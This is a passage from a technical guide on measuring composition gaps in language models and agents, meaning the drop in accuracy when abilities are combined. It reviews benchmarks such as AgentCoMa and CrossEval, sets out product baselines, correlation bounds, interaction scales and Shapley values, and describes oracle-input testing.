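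The gap also nearly disappears when both steps are of the same kind. The researchers tested 16 of the models on Bamboogle, a set of two-fact questions by Press and colleagues, and on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. On Bamboogle, the models got both facts right in 53% of cases on average and the whole question right in 52%. On MultiArith, they got almost all of the parts and whole problems right, and the average gap was below 1 percentage point.

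MultiArith's arithmetic is about as hard as AgentCoMa's, so AgentCoMa's difficulty can't come just from having two steps. Bamboogle is the better comparison, though, because scores near 100% on MultiArith leave little room for a gap. MultiArith also dates from 2015, so models may have seen its questions in training.

Length accounts for part of the gap. The arithmetic form is about as long as the compound question, but the common-sense form is about a third shorter. When the researchers added the unneeded numbers to the common-sense form, accuracy on that step fell by an average of 7 points across the 16 models, compared with an average gap of 29 points. The effect was small for large models (93.9% to 91.7% for Llama 3.3 70B), but accuracy fell from 81.1% to 62.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Distracting detail may therefore explain much of the smaller model's 35-point gap.

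The separate questions also give the model an advantage by showing it which step to take. A model asked which items are electrical can't overlook that this matters. The researchers partly tested this by prompting models to ask themselves such follow-up questions before answering. This reduced the average gap only from 29 to 27 points, so failing to notice the step is probably not the main cause. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.3% to 44.4% on the compound questions, while a small reasoning model called Art fell from 33.9% to 20.0%.

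Two weaknesses remain. Each model answered each form only once, so it may have got some steps right by luck. Answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). The researchers considered this generous for two-step questions, but anyone repeating the study with newer reasoning models should count how many answers reach the limit.

#### Commercial models

Alazraki and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of eight commercial models. They don't report the share of items on which each model got both steps right, but it can't exceed the lower of the model's scores on the two separate steps or fall below the sum of those scores minus 100. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, that share is between 86% and 92%, so the gap is between 15 and 21 points.

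| Model | Common sense | Arithmetic | Whole | Possible gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 60% | 28% | 0 to 32 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 76% | 68% | −20 to 4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 84% | 84% | 68% | 0 to 16 |
| o1 | 80% | 84% | 60% | 4 to 20 |
| o3-mini | 88% | 88% | 72% | 4 to 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 84% | 90% | 46% | 28 to 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 98% | 67% | 25 to 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 94% | 71% | 15 to 21 |

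The Google models clearly had a gap. The evidence for the OpenAI models is weaker, and GPT-4o may have had no gap. The OpenAI models answered only 60 questions, and their scores are all multiples of 4%, which would fit an even smaller set of 25 questions.

The researchers tested no Claude models and none of the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. In October 2025, the AgentCoMa leaderboard listed only 16 of the open models from the original study. The gap was smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash than for its predecessor, but this one comparison is too little evidence to estimate how today's models would do.

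### Matched categories in CrossEval

Some tasks are hard to split into two short questions. For example, a developer may give a model the code of a web application and ask what it does, which requires reading a long text and understanding code. For such tasks, Zhong and colleagues matched categories instead of individual items in their benchmark, CrossEval.

The researchers chose seven abilities: English, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use, long context and Spanish. They also chose seven pairs that are common in public collections of user requests, such as coding with reasoning or tool use with coding. Each of the 14 categories has 100 prompts, of which 10 are easy, 30 medium and 60 hard. Writers drew a type of task at random from a detailed list and wrote a prompt for it. Experts rated sample answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o then used these rated samples as a guide to score 17 models,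 and the researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 to 100.

"Law of the Weakest Link" is named after its main result, that models tend to score near or below their weaker ability on tasks that combine two abilities. A score below the weaker ability doesn't prove that the abilities interact, since two imperfect steps in a row could also produce it.

This law is based on 58 scores, 38 of them lower than the model's scores on both individual abilities. These scores come only from cases in which the two abilities differed by more than 3 points. The full results contain 83 scores for pairs of abilities. Of the 25 left out, two have no tool-use score for comparison and 23 involve abilities of nearly equal strength. Three of those 23, all for coding with reasoning, were 0.5 to 1.7 points higher than both individual scores, so the 58 scores leave out the few possible cases of synergy.

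Chance could easily explain those three cases, and some of the 58 as well. A difference of 3 points on the converted scale is about 0.12 points on the original five-point scale. If ratings typically vary by one point from prompt to prompt, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.1, or about 2.5 converted points.

#### How much the separate prompts matter

The Spanish pairs give some idea of how much prompt difficulty contributes to the low scores for pairs. The writers translated existing prompts for these pairs instead of writing new ones, so the Spanish-with-reasoning category contains the same tasks as the reasoning category.

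When the combined test uses the same tasks as the single-ability test, most of the difference disappears. On average, the 17 models scored 1.6 points lower on the Spanish version of the reasoning prompts, and five of them scored higher. In image recognition, the 12 models with scores in both languages lost an average of 0.6 points. By contrast, the models scored 9.5 points lower on coding with long context, which has its own prompts, than on coding alone. This pattern could mean that the separately written prompts are harder, or that Spanish is easy to add to another ability.

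The translations also make the weakest-link pattern less surprising. Most models scored higher for Spanish than for reasoning or image recognition. They should therefore score about the same on a translated reasoning prompt as on the original, which is close to their score for reasoning, the weaker ability. The Spanish pairs supply 25 of the 58 scores.

#### Raising one ability at a time

To try to improve single abilities, the researchers had GPT-4o write instructions for one ability at a time and refine them over 100 rounds, using answers and ratings from CrossEval. They tested the instructions on Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores for image recognition and reasoning changed as follows.

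| Model | Instructions for | Image recognition | Reasoning | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Image recognition | +3.7 | −1.4 | +4.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Reasoning | −1.0 | +2.9 | −3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Image recognition | +6.2 | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reasoning | +5.7 | +3.5 | +2.7 |

Claude's results fit the weakest-link pattern, because the score for the pair rose and fell with image recognition, its weaker ability. Gemini's results are harder to interpret, because its image recognition improved by 6.2 points without helping the pair, perhaps because reasoning got worse and became the weaker ability. Across all three pairs and both models, one ability rose while the other fell in ten cases, and the score for the pair followed the weaker ability in nine of them.

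This is better evidence than comparing different models, because the researchers changed something and observed the result. But the instructions rarely changed one ability alone. They also came from CrossEval's own answers and ratings, so they may have taught the models what this judge rates highly as well as improving the ability.

#### The judge and the age of the models

GPT-4o is an imperfect judge. Its ratings had an overall correlation of about 0.70 with the experts' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.50 for English but 0.78 for image recognition with reasoning. If GPT-4o is stricter in some categories than in others, the difference will look like a strength or weakness of the models. The choice of judge also affects the main result. Scores for pairs of abilities clustered slightly below the weaker ability's score with GPT-4o as judge, and slightly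 above it with Claude. The finding that the weaker ability limits the pair therefore seems fairly secure, but the claim that pairs do even worse than the weaker ability seems much less so.

The models date from 2024 and include Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and o1-preview. Tool use was the weakest ability then. Only the three Llama models have a separate score for it, and all three scores are below 50. Agents have changed so much since then that these figures are weak evidence about tool use in current systems.

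AgentCoMa gives stronger evidence that combining abilities causes failures, because it tests each combined task alongside that task's own parts, and people find the combined task no harder than the parts. But CrossEval covers far more kinds of work. A tester can get some of both advantages by writing prompts for a broad range of categories, as in CrossEval, and then writing separate tests of the parts for a sample of those prompts.

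### What is known about the cause

Alazraki and colleagues investigated whether the models' training data, attention or neurons caused the gap. They estimated how familiar the questions were to the models using a measure based on each question's least predictable words. The compound questions were less predictable than either of their parts, which suggests that models see few questions of this mixed type in training.

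They examined attention only in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much weight the model gave to the question, as opposed to the text it had already written, while writing its answer. The score was 70.75 for compound questions, 71.49 for common sense and 72.20 for arithmetic. The differences are statistically significant, but they seem small next to a gap of 35 points.

Finally, the researchers identified the neurons that contributed most to the correct answer in two small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for compound questions overlapped by 39% with those for arithmetic and by only 3% with those for common sense. In the other model, the figures were 54% and 10%. The researchers conclude that the models treat compound questions as arithmetic problems and fail to use the neurons needed for common sense.

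This overlap may instead result from how the items were matched. In the garage example, the compound and arithmetic forms have the same answer and almost the same text, while the common-sense form has a different answer and no numbers. The method starts from the correct answer, so it would probably find more overlap with arithmetic even in a model that combined both abilities perfectly. A better test would compare the compound questions a model got right with those it got wrong.

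All three findings are correlational, because the researchers didn't change the training data, the attention or the neurons to see whether the gap would shrink. They also tested whether the order of the steps matters, using 30 new questions in which the arithmetic comes first. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.7% on the arithmetic steps, 70.0% on the common-sense steps and 36.7% on the full questions, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on the common-sense step coming first.

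Khandelwal and Pavlick studied how models compute two-step functions, in which the output of one function is the input of the next. In one task, the model had to turn "bogus" into its antonym, "authentic", and then into Spanish, "auténtico". The researchers translated the model's internal state at each layer into the words it most resembled. In the antonym task, the intermediate word appeared before the final answer. But when the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 was given a film title and had to produce the director's birth year, it produced correct years with no detectable trace of the director. Models apparently compute some two-step functions step by step and others directly.

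The method a model used had little to do with whether it succeeded, as the strength of the intermediate trace accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks. Trace strength was much more closely related to how the model represents words. In some tasks, roughly the same shift leads from each input's representation to that of its final answer, and models tended to compute these tasks directly. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation in trace strength between tasks. Both results are correlational. The intermediate answer also often appeared when the model got the whole wrong, so failing to find it can't fully explain the gap.

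In one causal experiment, researchers took an internal state from a run in which the model was looking for the German antonym of one word and inserted it into a run in which it was looking for the Spanish antonym of another. The original Spanish answer became less likely, and the Spanish antonym of the first word became more likely. The model was therefore using the intermediate word, not merely representing it. The effect was smaller in tasks about products and companies. The experiment explains how a model combines two steps when it succeeds, but not why it sometimes fails.

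Li and colleagues have causal evidence that too little reasoning can make models fail at long tasks. When they forced models to cut their reasoning short on single questions, accuracy fell in much the same pattern as when several questions shared a prompt. Too little reasoning is a less likely explanation for the AgentCoMa results, because those tasks have only two easy steps.

### A checklist for matched tests

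A tester could apply the lessons of both designs to the energy request from the first section. Suppose the test combines reading feature descriptions with extracting values. The compound question is which number belongs in West's empty cell for 2025, and the answer is 2,040. One part is to name the unit of the cost column. The other is to give the number after being told that the column is in euros per year. The following rules keep the three versions comparable.

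1. Use the same wording and the same material. All three versions should come with the same folder, including the two wrong files and the full report, and only the sentence that supplies or removes a step should change. A further version can ask for the unit and the number in one prompt while still stating the unit for the second question. If the system fails that too, the extra work may be the problem.

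2. Give the system the same tools and the same harness. Limits on tokens, time and retries should also be the same, and the tester should count the runs that reach them.

3. Score every version in the same way. A number is easy to mark by program, but the program should accept "2040 euros" as well as "2,040". The tester should read a sample of the failures on the whole and of the successes on the parts, because errors in either direction can create a false gap.

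4. Repeat each version several times, with small changes in wording, and keep only the items whose parts the system solves reliably.

5. Give the test to people who do this kind of work and let them use their usual tools. Each person should see only one version of an item, and several people should answer each version. If they also do worse on the whole, the compound question is probably harder in itself or badly worded. If they don't, the gap is more likely to come from the system, although a question that is easy for people can still be hard for a model for reasons unrelated to combining abilities.

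## Calculating what the parts alone predict

Once a tester has comparable results for the parts and the whole, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate the compound score that the parts predict. Researchers do this arithmetic in different ways, so the same results can yield a gap of 21 points, 23% or 30% between the predicted and actual scores.

Suppose a tester collects 200 requests like the analyst's question about energy costs, each with its own folder of files. The system attempts each whole request and, separately, each of its four steps, with the same folders. When the steps are tested separately, it chooses the right dataset in 190 cases (95%), reads the feature descriptions correctly in 180 (90%), extracts the missing value in 184 (92%) and writes correct code in 194 (97%). It answers 110 of the whole requests correctly, so its compound accuracy, *C*, is 55%.

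### Three measures of the same failures

The four accuracies don't show how often the system gets all four steps right for the same request. The tester has to count that item by item. In this example, the resulting share, *J* (for "joint"), is 152 out of 200, or 76%.

| | Whole right | Whole wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts right | 106 | 46 | 152 |
| At least one part wrong | 4 | 44 | 48 |
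| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The composition gap is *J* − *C*, which is 76 − 55 = 21 points. Alazraki and colleagues report the gap this way for AgentCoMa. Khandelwal and Pavlick instead define it as the proportion of examples with every part right and the whole wrong, which is 46 out of 200, or 23%. Their figure is larger because *J* − *C* is reduced by the four requests the system solved as a whole after failing a part. Yu and colleagues count failures only among the items whose parts the model has solved, which gives 46 out of 152, or 30%.

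This conditional rate can be well above zero even when the abilities don't interact. Suppose the system's errors are random, with a 10% risk of misreading any description, however clear, and fixed risks for the other steps. It would get all four parts right for about 76% of requests and the whole right equally often, so the composition gap would be zero. But it would still fail about 24% of the whole requests whose parts it had solved, because reading a description correctly once doesn't guarantee reading it correctly again. Random errors lower *J* and *C* equally, so they don't change the gap. The conditional rate is meaningful only for parts that the system solves reliably.

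If one success in several attempts is enough to count an item as solved, even *J* − *C* can mislead. A model with a 30% chance of solving each of two parts has an 89% chance of solving both at least once, given eight attempts at each. If the abilities don't interact, each attempt at the whole has a 9% chance of success, and eight attempts produce at least one success 53% of the time. The tester would report a gap of 36 points that comes entirely from the counting rule.

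Wang and colleagues use this one-in-eight rule. Their measure is less exposed to the issue because it includes only problems that the model fails even with the correct intermediate answers in the prompt. But they didn't separately test the final step, which joins those answers, because that would have given away the solution. A model that is simply bad at that step therefore increases their gap. They also rechecked 18 problems they had labelled as genuine failures to combine steps and found that five had defective reference answers.

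### Multiplying the accuracies

The no-interaction baseline is the compound score to expect if each ability works in the compound task exactly as well as it does alone. When the parts and the whole use the same items, *J* estimates this baseline directly. Often they don't, or a published report gives only an average for each ability. The usual solution is to multiply the accuracies:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.763

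The parts then predict a compound score of 76.3%. Multiplying is correct only if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another.

Real errors often fall on the same items, because some folders are messier than others. Suppose half the folders are tidy and the system never fails on them, while on the messy half it gets each of two steps right 60% of the time. Its accuracy on each step is 80%, so the product is 64%. But it gets both steps right on all of the tidy folders and 36% of the messy ones, or 68% overall. The product is too low, and a tester who relies on it could miss a small negative interaction. In AgentCoMa, the product of the two accuracies is within 2 points of the measured *J* for the 16 models with detailed results.

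*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) used the product to study how well models chain two school maths problems. In each of its 1,200 pairs, the answer to the first question replaces a number in the second. In one pair, the first answer is the number of female unicorns in Scotland, which becomes the size of a locker in the second question. A model that gets 90% on each set of questions should solve 81% of the pairs, but most models did worse than their product. In four model families, the cheaper model did about as well as the expensive one on separate questions, or slightly worse, but it fell short of its product by 2 to 12 times as much. The models tested were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

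The product doesn't show which question caused the shortfall, so the researchers also looked at each question separately. Some models did worse on the first question because a second one followed it, often overlooking a word such as "each". Some also did worse on the second question than they did when it was asked alone, even after they had solved the first and only had to insert its answer. An unrelated first question had little effect on performance, so the extra text probably wasn't the main reason they did worse on the second.

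### The range that correlation allows

A tester who has only the four accuracies can't know how far the errors overlap, but can calculate the lowest and highest possible number of folders without mistakes. In the 200 folders, the system made 10 mistakes in choosing a dataset, 20 in reading descriptions, 16 in extraction and 6 in coding, a total of 52. If every mistake falls in a different folder, 148 folders (74%) have no mistakes. If the mistakes overlap as much as possible, the 20 folders with misread descriptions contain all the others, and 180 folders (90%) have no mistakes.

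For any pattern of correlation between the parts, *J* for *k* parts can't be lower than the sum of their accuracies minus (*k* − 1), or higher than the accuracy of the weakest part. In the example, the lower limit is 3.74 − 3 = 0.74 and the upper limit is 0.90.

Adding steps quickly makes the range too wide to be useful. For ten steps at 95% each, the product is 60%, but the range runs from 50% to 95%. For twenty steps, the lower limit is zero, so no compound score could fall below it. For long tasks, the tester has to measure *J* or defend the assumption of independence.

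### Interpreting a score of 55%

The system's 55% is well below the range of 74% to 90%, and no correlation between errors on the separate parts can explain a result that low. Bad luck on the whole requests is also an unlikely explanation, since 110 successes in 200 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 62%. The accuracies of the parts are uncertain too, but even if the tester had measured each part on a different set of 200 folders, the 19-point shortfall below 74% would have an interval of about 9 to 29 points.

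Using the same folders throughout makes the estimate more precise. The composition gap of 21 points then has an interval of about 15 to 27. With separate folders, the shortfall below the product would have an interval of about 12 to 30.

A score of 70% would have been inconclusive. It is also below 74%, but its interval of 63% to 76% overlaps the range that the parts allow.

The calculation assumes that every step is necessary and that the system never corrects an error. But a column name in the folder may include the unit, so that the system can skip the description, and a system may notice a mistake and fix it. In both cases, the compound score should be higher than the calculation predicts. These exceptions therefore can't explain why the score is so low, though they could hide a negative interaction in a system that scored 76%.

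Lucky guesses also raise the expected score. The energy request has only four possible answers, so a system that makes a mistake and then names a region at random will be right a quarter of the time. That would raise the prediction from 76% to 82%. A tester can largely prevent this by asking for the percentage as well as the region.

If an ability is missing from the list, the prediction will be too high. Suppose the requests also require the system to question implausible results, which it does correctly 72% of the time. Multiplying by this fifth accuracy lowers the prediction to 55%, and the four listed abilities would then be working together exactly as well as they do alone. The prediction will also be too high if the whole requests are harder than the separate tests or are marked more strictly. The tester can therefore conclude that the four error rates don't account for the score, but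 needs further tests to show that the abilities interfere with each other.

### Scoring below the weakest part

The predicted score of 76.3% is lower than the system's accuracy on any single step. A compound score below the accuracy on the weakest step is therefore evidence of interaction only if it is also below this no-interaction baseline.

CrossEval scores are average ratings, not success rates, so multiplying the scores for two abilities doesn't predict the score for tasks that need both. This applies to the 38 combined scores that Zhong and colleagues found to be lower than those for both individual abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 74.0 for coding, 71.5 for reasoning and 71.4 for tasks that need both. If these were success rates, the first two would predict 53% for the combined tasks, and the model would appear to show strong synergy.

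But 74.0 is only a converted average rating of 3.95 out of 5. That average could come from nearly every answer earning a 4, or from excellent answers balancing out poor ones. To calculate a baseline, the researchers would have to choose a rating that counts as success, such as 4, and report the share of answers that reach it in each category.

### When the whole does better than predicted

Interaction can also be positive. In the energy request, a system that has misread the cost column may notice that a 91% fall for West is absurd and reread the description. In a separate test of reading descriptions, it would not see that figure and so would not have the same reason to reread.

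Suppose the system catches and corrects half of its misreadings in this way. Its effective accuracy on descriptions rises from 90% to 95%, and the expected compound score rises from 76.3% to 80.5%. A tester who knew only the four accuracies couldn't recognise this as positive interaction, because overlapping errors could produce the same score. Comparing *C* with a measured *J* would reveal the interaction. Overlapping errors alone couldn't explain a score clearly above 90%, but lucky answers or easier compound items still could.

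Positive and negative interactions can also cancel out. A system might correct some misreadings but drop units when a folder is large, and still score the baseline 76%. A compound score equal to the baseline therefore shows only that gains and losses balance on average.

### Needing every ability, or making up for a weak one

So far, the calculation has treated every step as necessary, but in some tasks a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Item-response models, which researchers use to study educational tests, cover both situations. They use right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty.

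*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies both types to planning by language models. In a compensatory model, the abilities are added together before the total is converted into a probability. In a conjunctive or non-compensatory model, each ability has its own probability of success, and these are multiplied. For two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, the formulas are:

- Compensatory: *P* = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − *d*)
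- Conjunctive: *P* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Both *d* and *b* stand for difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The conjunctive formula is the product baseline applied to one system and one question.

Suppose one system is excellent at coding (3) but poor at reading descriptions (−1), while another is fairly good at both (1 and 1). With all difficulties set to zero, the compensatory model predicts 88% for both, because each system's abilities add up to 2. The conjunctive model predicts 26% for the uneven system and 53% for the balanced one. For the energy request, the conjunctive prediction is more plausible, since good code can't make up for a wrong unit unless running the code reveals the mistake.

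*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler conjunctive model called DINA, which treats each ability as either mastered or not. For each question, DINA assigns one probability of a correct answer to systems that have mastered all the required abilities and another, the guessing rate, to systems that lack at least one. The energy question would have a guessing rate of about 25% if systems lacking a required ability named a region at random.

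Both patterns occur in real tests. *SkillEval* (2026) estimated the skills of 3,811 language models from their answers. One question, about people trading books, requires following a sequence of events and tracking who has which object. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, those with only one skill 33% or 22%, depending on the skill, and those with neither 10%. Another question involves a word limit and dialogue in Urdu. Models skilled only with word limits solved it 97% of the time, those skilled only in Urdu 42%, and those with neither skill 12%.

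It can be hard to tell from test results which type of model is right. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) describes earlier work in which both types gave fairly similar estimates of ability. In a 2016 study, DeMars generated artificial answers with a non-compensatory model and fitted both types to them. The compensatory model's estimates were almost as accurate, even though it was the wrong model for those answers. The good fit of a compensatory model is therefore weak evidence that one ability can replace another. Systems with uneven abilities are the most informative, because the two types predict very different results for them.

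### Differences and ratios can disagree

Whether two abilities interact can depend on how the tester compares success rates. On the book-trading question, models with neither skill succeed 10% of the time. One skill adds 23 percentage points and the other adds 12, so addition predicts 45% for models with both. Their actual rate is 74%, which looks like a large positive interaction. But one skill also multiplies the 10% rate by 3.3 and the other by 2.2. Multiplying by both predicts 73%, which leaves almost no interaction.

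*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction on both of these scales and on a third, which uses odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The table applies all three scales to the book-trading question and shows what the results would be if models with both skills had scored only 60%.

| Scale | Predicted rate with both skills | Interaction at the actual 74% | Interaction at an imagined 60% |
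|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | 45% | Positive | Positive |
| Ratios | 73% | Almost none | Negative |
| Odds ratios | 56% | Positive | Slightly positive |

At 60%, the interaction is positive when measured in differences and negative when measured in ratios. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, warns about this kind of reversal. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if both factors affect the outcome, there must be an interaction in differences, in ratios or in both.

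The tester therefore has to choose a scale before looking at the results, and it should fit how the task works. When every step of a task is necessary, the steps' success rates multiply, so ratios are the natural choice. *Annual Research Review* similarly recommends a multiplicative model because it assumes that risk factors act in successive stages. Differences are better for practical questions, such as how many more reports will be correct if a developer improves one ability. Factorial experiments, which vary two or more conditions at once, require the same choice.

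Some interactions don't depend on the scale. Suppose a longer feature description raises a system's score when the folder holds one file but lowers it when the folder holds three. No change of scale that preserves the order of the scores can remove this reversal. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about genes that increase a trait in one environment and decrease it in another.

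### Small skills that fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) compares the accuracy of combined skills with the product of their separate accuracies. The researchers taught language models small skills without changing the models. Each skill is a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned vectors that precedes the input and makes the model perform one operation.

Six of the skills transform strings of digits. For example, one moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another then swaps neighbouring digits to give 66747328. The researchers tested 27 ordered pairs of digit skills on four models. On three more models, they tested skills that edit a name or a total in a short record, using only pairs in which both skills reached at least 90% alone.

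The researchers combined the skills in either one call or two. In one call, the model received both blocks and had to give the final result. In two calls, it applied one skill, and the researchers then gave its output back to it with the other skill. Mean accuracy was at most 7.6% in one call, compared with 88.2% to 100% in two. For the record-editing pairs, the range described above rules out correlated errors as the explanation for the low one-call accuracy, because two skills that each work on 90% of items must both work on at least 80% of them.

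For the digit skills, the researchers used the product as the baseline. They trained each skill three times on different samples of examples, and counted a pair as interfering if its accuracy in one call was significantly below the product in at least two of the three versions. All 27 pairs met this standard on all four models. On the largest model, the product was 88.5% (98.7% without one version in which a skill had failed to train properly), while accuracy in one call was about 1%. The significance test does not account for the inputs shared between the separate and combined tests, but that hardly matters when the difference is so large.

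Comparing two calls with one isn't perfectly fair, since two calls give the model more computation and a written intermediate result. The skills could also work in one call, with a median accuracy of 100%, when the researchers paired them with operations that the models had already learned and that had appeared during the skills' training.

#### Replacing one skill with its equal

Position explains some of the failures. In these tests, a digit skill normally came directly before its input, and leaving 20 empty positions between them suppressed its effect in 63 of 66 cases. The researchers therefore retrained the skills with random material inserted before the digits. On the smallest model, every retrained skill scored 100% alone and worked with such insertions, but pairs of them in one call still had a median accuracy of only 0.3%.

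A further experiment tested whether two skills with the same function are interchangeable. The researchers retrained each skill alongside particular partners on two models, which raised the pairs' median accuracy to 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced the partners with separately trained versions that performed the same operations. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The researchers designed this test after seeing earlier results and ran it on only two models, so it needs repeating. Still, it shows a limit of any baseline built from separate accuracies. The original and replacement skills both scored high alone but performed very differently in combination, so their separate scores could not have predicted which pairs would work.

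Retraining a skill to work in combination with another can also make it worse on its own. After ordinary retraining on eight examples of the combined task, the retrained skill had a median accuracy of only 0.9% to 23.0% on its original task. Training on the original task at the same time kept the median between 88.9% and 99.0%, but required twice as many examples. A developer who improves a model's score on a combined task should therefore measure the separate skills again before calculating a new baseline.

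#### How far the result applies to agents

The researchers don't extend these figures to agents. They told the model which skills to use and in what order, so they didn't test whether it could choose the skills or plan the order itself. They also didn't test longer chains of skills or let the model write out its reasoning. The skills in the study were learned vectors for artificial tasks, while agents mostly use skills written as text or code.

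One experiment replaced the learned vectors with written instructions and worked examples, which is closer to normal practice. On the largest record-editing model, 17 of 29 skill pairs then had an accuracy in one call within 10 points of their accuracy in two calls. Ten pairs still interfered, including all six in which the order of the edits affects the result. When the two skills edited different fields of the record, using one call instead of two lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points with written instructions and 97.8 points with learned vectors.

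An agent working on the energy request would usually open a file and read the result before writing code, which is more like two calls than one. The near-total failures in one call are therefore a poor guide to how often such an agent would fail. To test this directly, the researchers suggest giving agents a fixed set of goals and skills, then counting separately how often an agent chooses the wrong skills and how often it chooses the right ones but fails to carry them out.

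## Supplying correct intermediate results to find the failing combination

A composition gap shows that a system does worse on whole tasks than on their parts, but not which steps are responsible. To find those steps, a tester can repeat the whole task but give the system an oracle input, meaning a correct intermediate result such as the right file, so that one step can't fail. The tester records the final score, then repeats this with the correct result for a different step, and then for several steps at once. If the score rises only when the system gets the correct results for two steps together, the tester has found a failing combination.

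### An invented example with two kinds of help

Suppose a system attempts 100 requests like the analyst's question about energy costs, each under four conditions: with no help, with the right dataset named in the prompt, with clear feature descriptions in place of vague column notes, and with both kinds of help. The scores are invented.

| | Original descriptions | Clear descriptions |
|---|---|---|
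| System chooses the dataset | 40% | 52% |
| Prompt names the dataset | 46% | 80% |

Naming the dataset adds 6 points by itself, and clear descriptions add 12. If the two effects simply added up, the system would score 58% with both. It scores 80%, and the difference is called the interaction contrast:

80 − 46 − 52 + 40 = 22 points

Put another way, naming the dataset adds 6 points when the descriptions are vague and 28 when they are clear.

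If help never turns a right answer into a wrong one and the system gives the same answer every time, the contrast equals the number of requests that need both kinds of help minus the number that either kind alone would fix. At least 22 of the 100 requests therefore need both. A tester who tried only one kind at a time would have seen small gains and might have concluded that neither step mattered much.

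A positive contrast can arise even when two abilities don't interfere, because two necessary steps that fail independently will both fail on some requests, and those requests need both kinds of help. In the example, the system scores 52% when it has to choose the dataset and 80% when it doesn't, so it apparently chooses correctly 65% of the time. The same calculation gives 57.5% for the original descriptions. If the failures were independent, the score without help would be 0.65 × 0.575 × 80%, or about 30%, and the contrast would be 12 points. The actual score is 40%, which adds 10 points to the contrast, because the two failures tend to occur on the same requests.

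Interference can even make the contrast negative. If searching a folder makes the system misread descriptions, naming the dataset would remove the cause, and a clear description might prevent the misreading, so either repair alone could be enough. A tester can use the contrast to decide which repairs to combine, but still needs a no-interaction baseline to detect interference.

A contrast is also less precise than any of the four scores used to calculate it. If each condition used a different set of 100 requests, the 95% interval would run from 3 to 41 points. Using the same 100 requests in every condition would narrow it to about 14 to 30 points, if exactly 22 requests need both kinds of help and there are none for which either kind alone would be enough.

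### Dividing the gain with Shapley values

Together, the two kinds of help add 40 points, and a developer may want to know how much of that gain to credit to each. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the gain by averaging what each kind of help adds over every order in which the tester could introduce them. Naming the dataset adds 6 points if it comes first and 28 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 17. Clear descriptions add 12 points if they come first and 34 if they come second, so their value is 23, and the two values always sum to the whole gain.

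They don't reveal the interaction, however. Three very different systems can have the same Shapley values:

| System | No help | Dataset named | Clear descriptions | Both | Shapley values | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 46% | 52% | 80% | 17 and 23 | +22 |
| B | 40% | 57% | 63% | 80% | 17 and 23 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 68% | 74% | 80% | 17 and 23 | −22 |

A developer who can only rewrite the descriptions would gain 34 points with system C but 12 with system A, although the Shapley value is 23 for both. A tester should therefore report the contrast with the Shapley values, and preferably the four scores too.

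With more than two steps, the contrast for a pair depends on which other steps the tester has supplied. The Shapley interaction index, which *Det-MASO* (2026) uses to study how agents cooperate, is a weighted average of the contrast over all those backgrounds. For steps *i* and *j* and a set *S* of other supplied steps, each contrast is

*v*(*S* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*)

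where *v* is the score. This average can hide differences too. A pair may have a large contrast when nothing else is supplied and none when everything else is.

### Revealing the steps in order

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) automates the method for questions with several steps. In one example, a school maths problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much she earns a day. A "teacher" model splits the solution into adding the eggs she uses (3 + 4 = 7), subtracting them from the total (16 − 7 = 9) and multiplying by the price (9 × $2 = $18).

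The teacher then writes scaffolded variants, versions of the question with the first steps already solved. In the first variant, the teacher states that Janet uses 7 eggs, and in the second it adds that 9 remain. If a model fails the original question and the first variant but solves the second, its minimum scaffolding level is 2. A level of 0 means the model needed no help, and −1 means it failed every variant.

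The teacher can make mistakes, so the researchers kept a question only if the teacher reached the right final answer from all of its variants. A wrong intermediate result would probably have led to a wrong answer from at least one variant. They also had the teacher list 20 or 40 broader skills for each benchmark and assign every step to one of them. The teacher for three benchmarks was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model.

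| Benchmark | Subject | Questions kept | Scores without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToT Arithmetic | Dates, times and schedules | 1,448 of 1,850 | 18–46% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 1,176 of 1,319 | 78–94% |
| Math-Hard | Difficult maths | 773 of 1,324 | 25–46% |

The filter probably made Math-Hard easier. One model scored 36.6% on the full set and 46.4% on the questions that remained.

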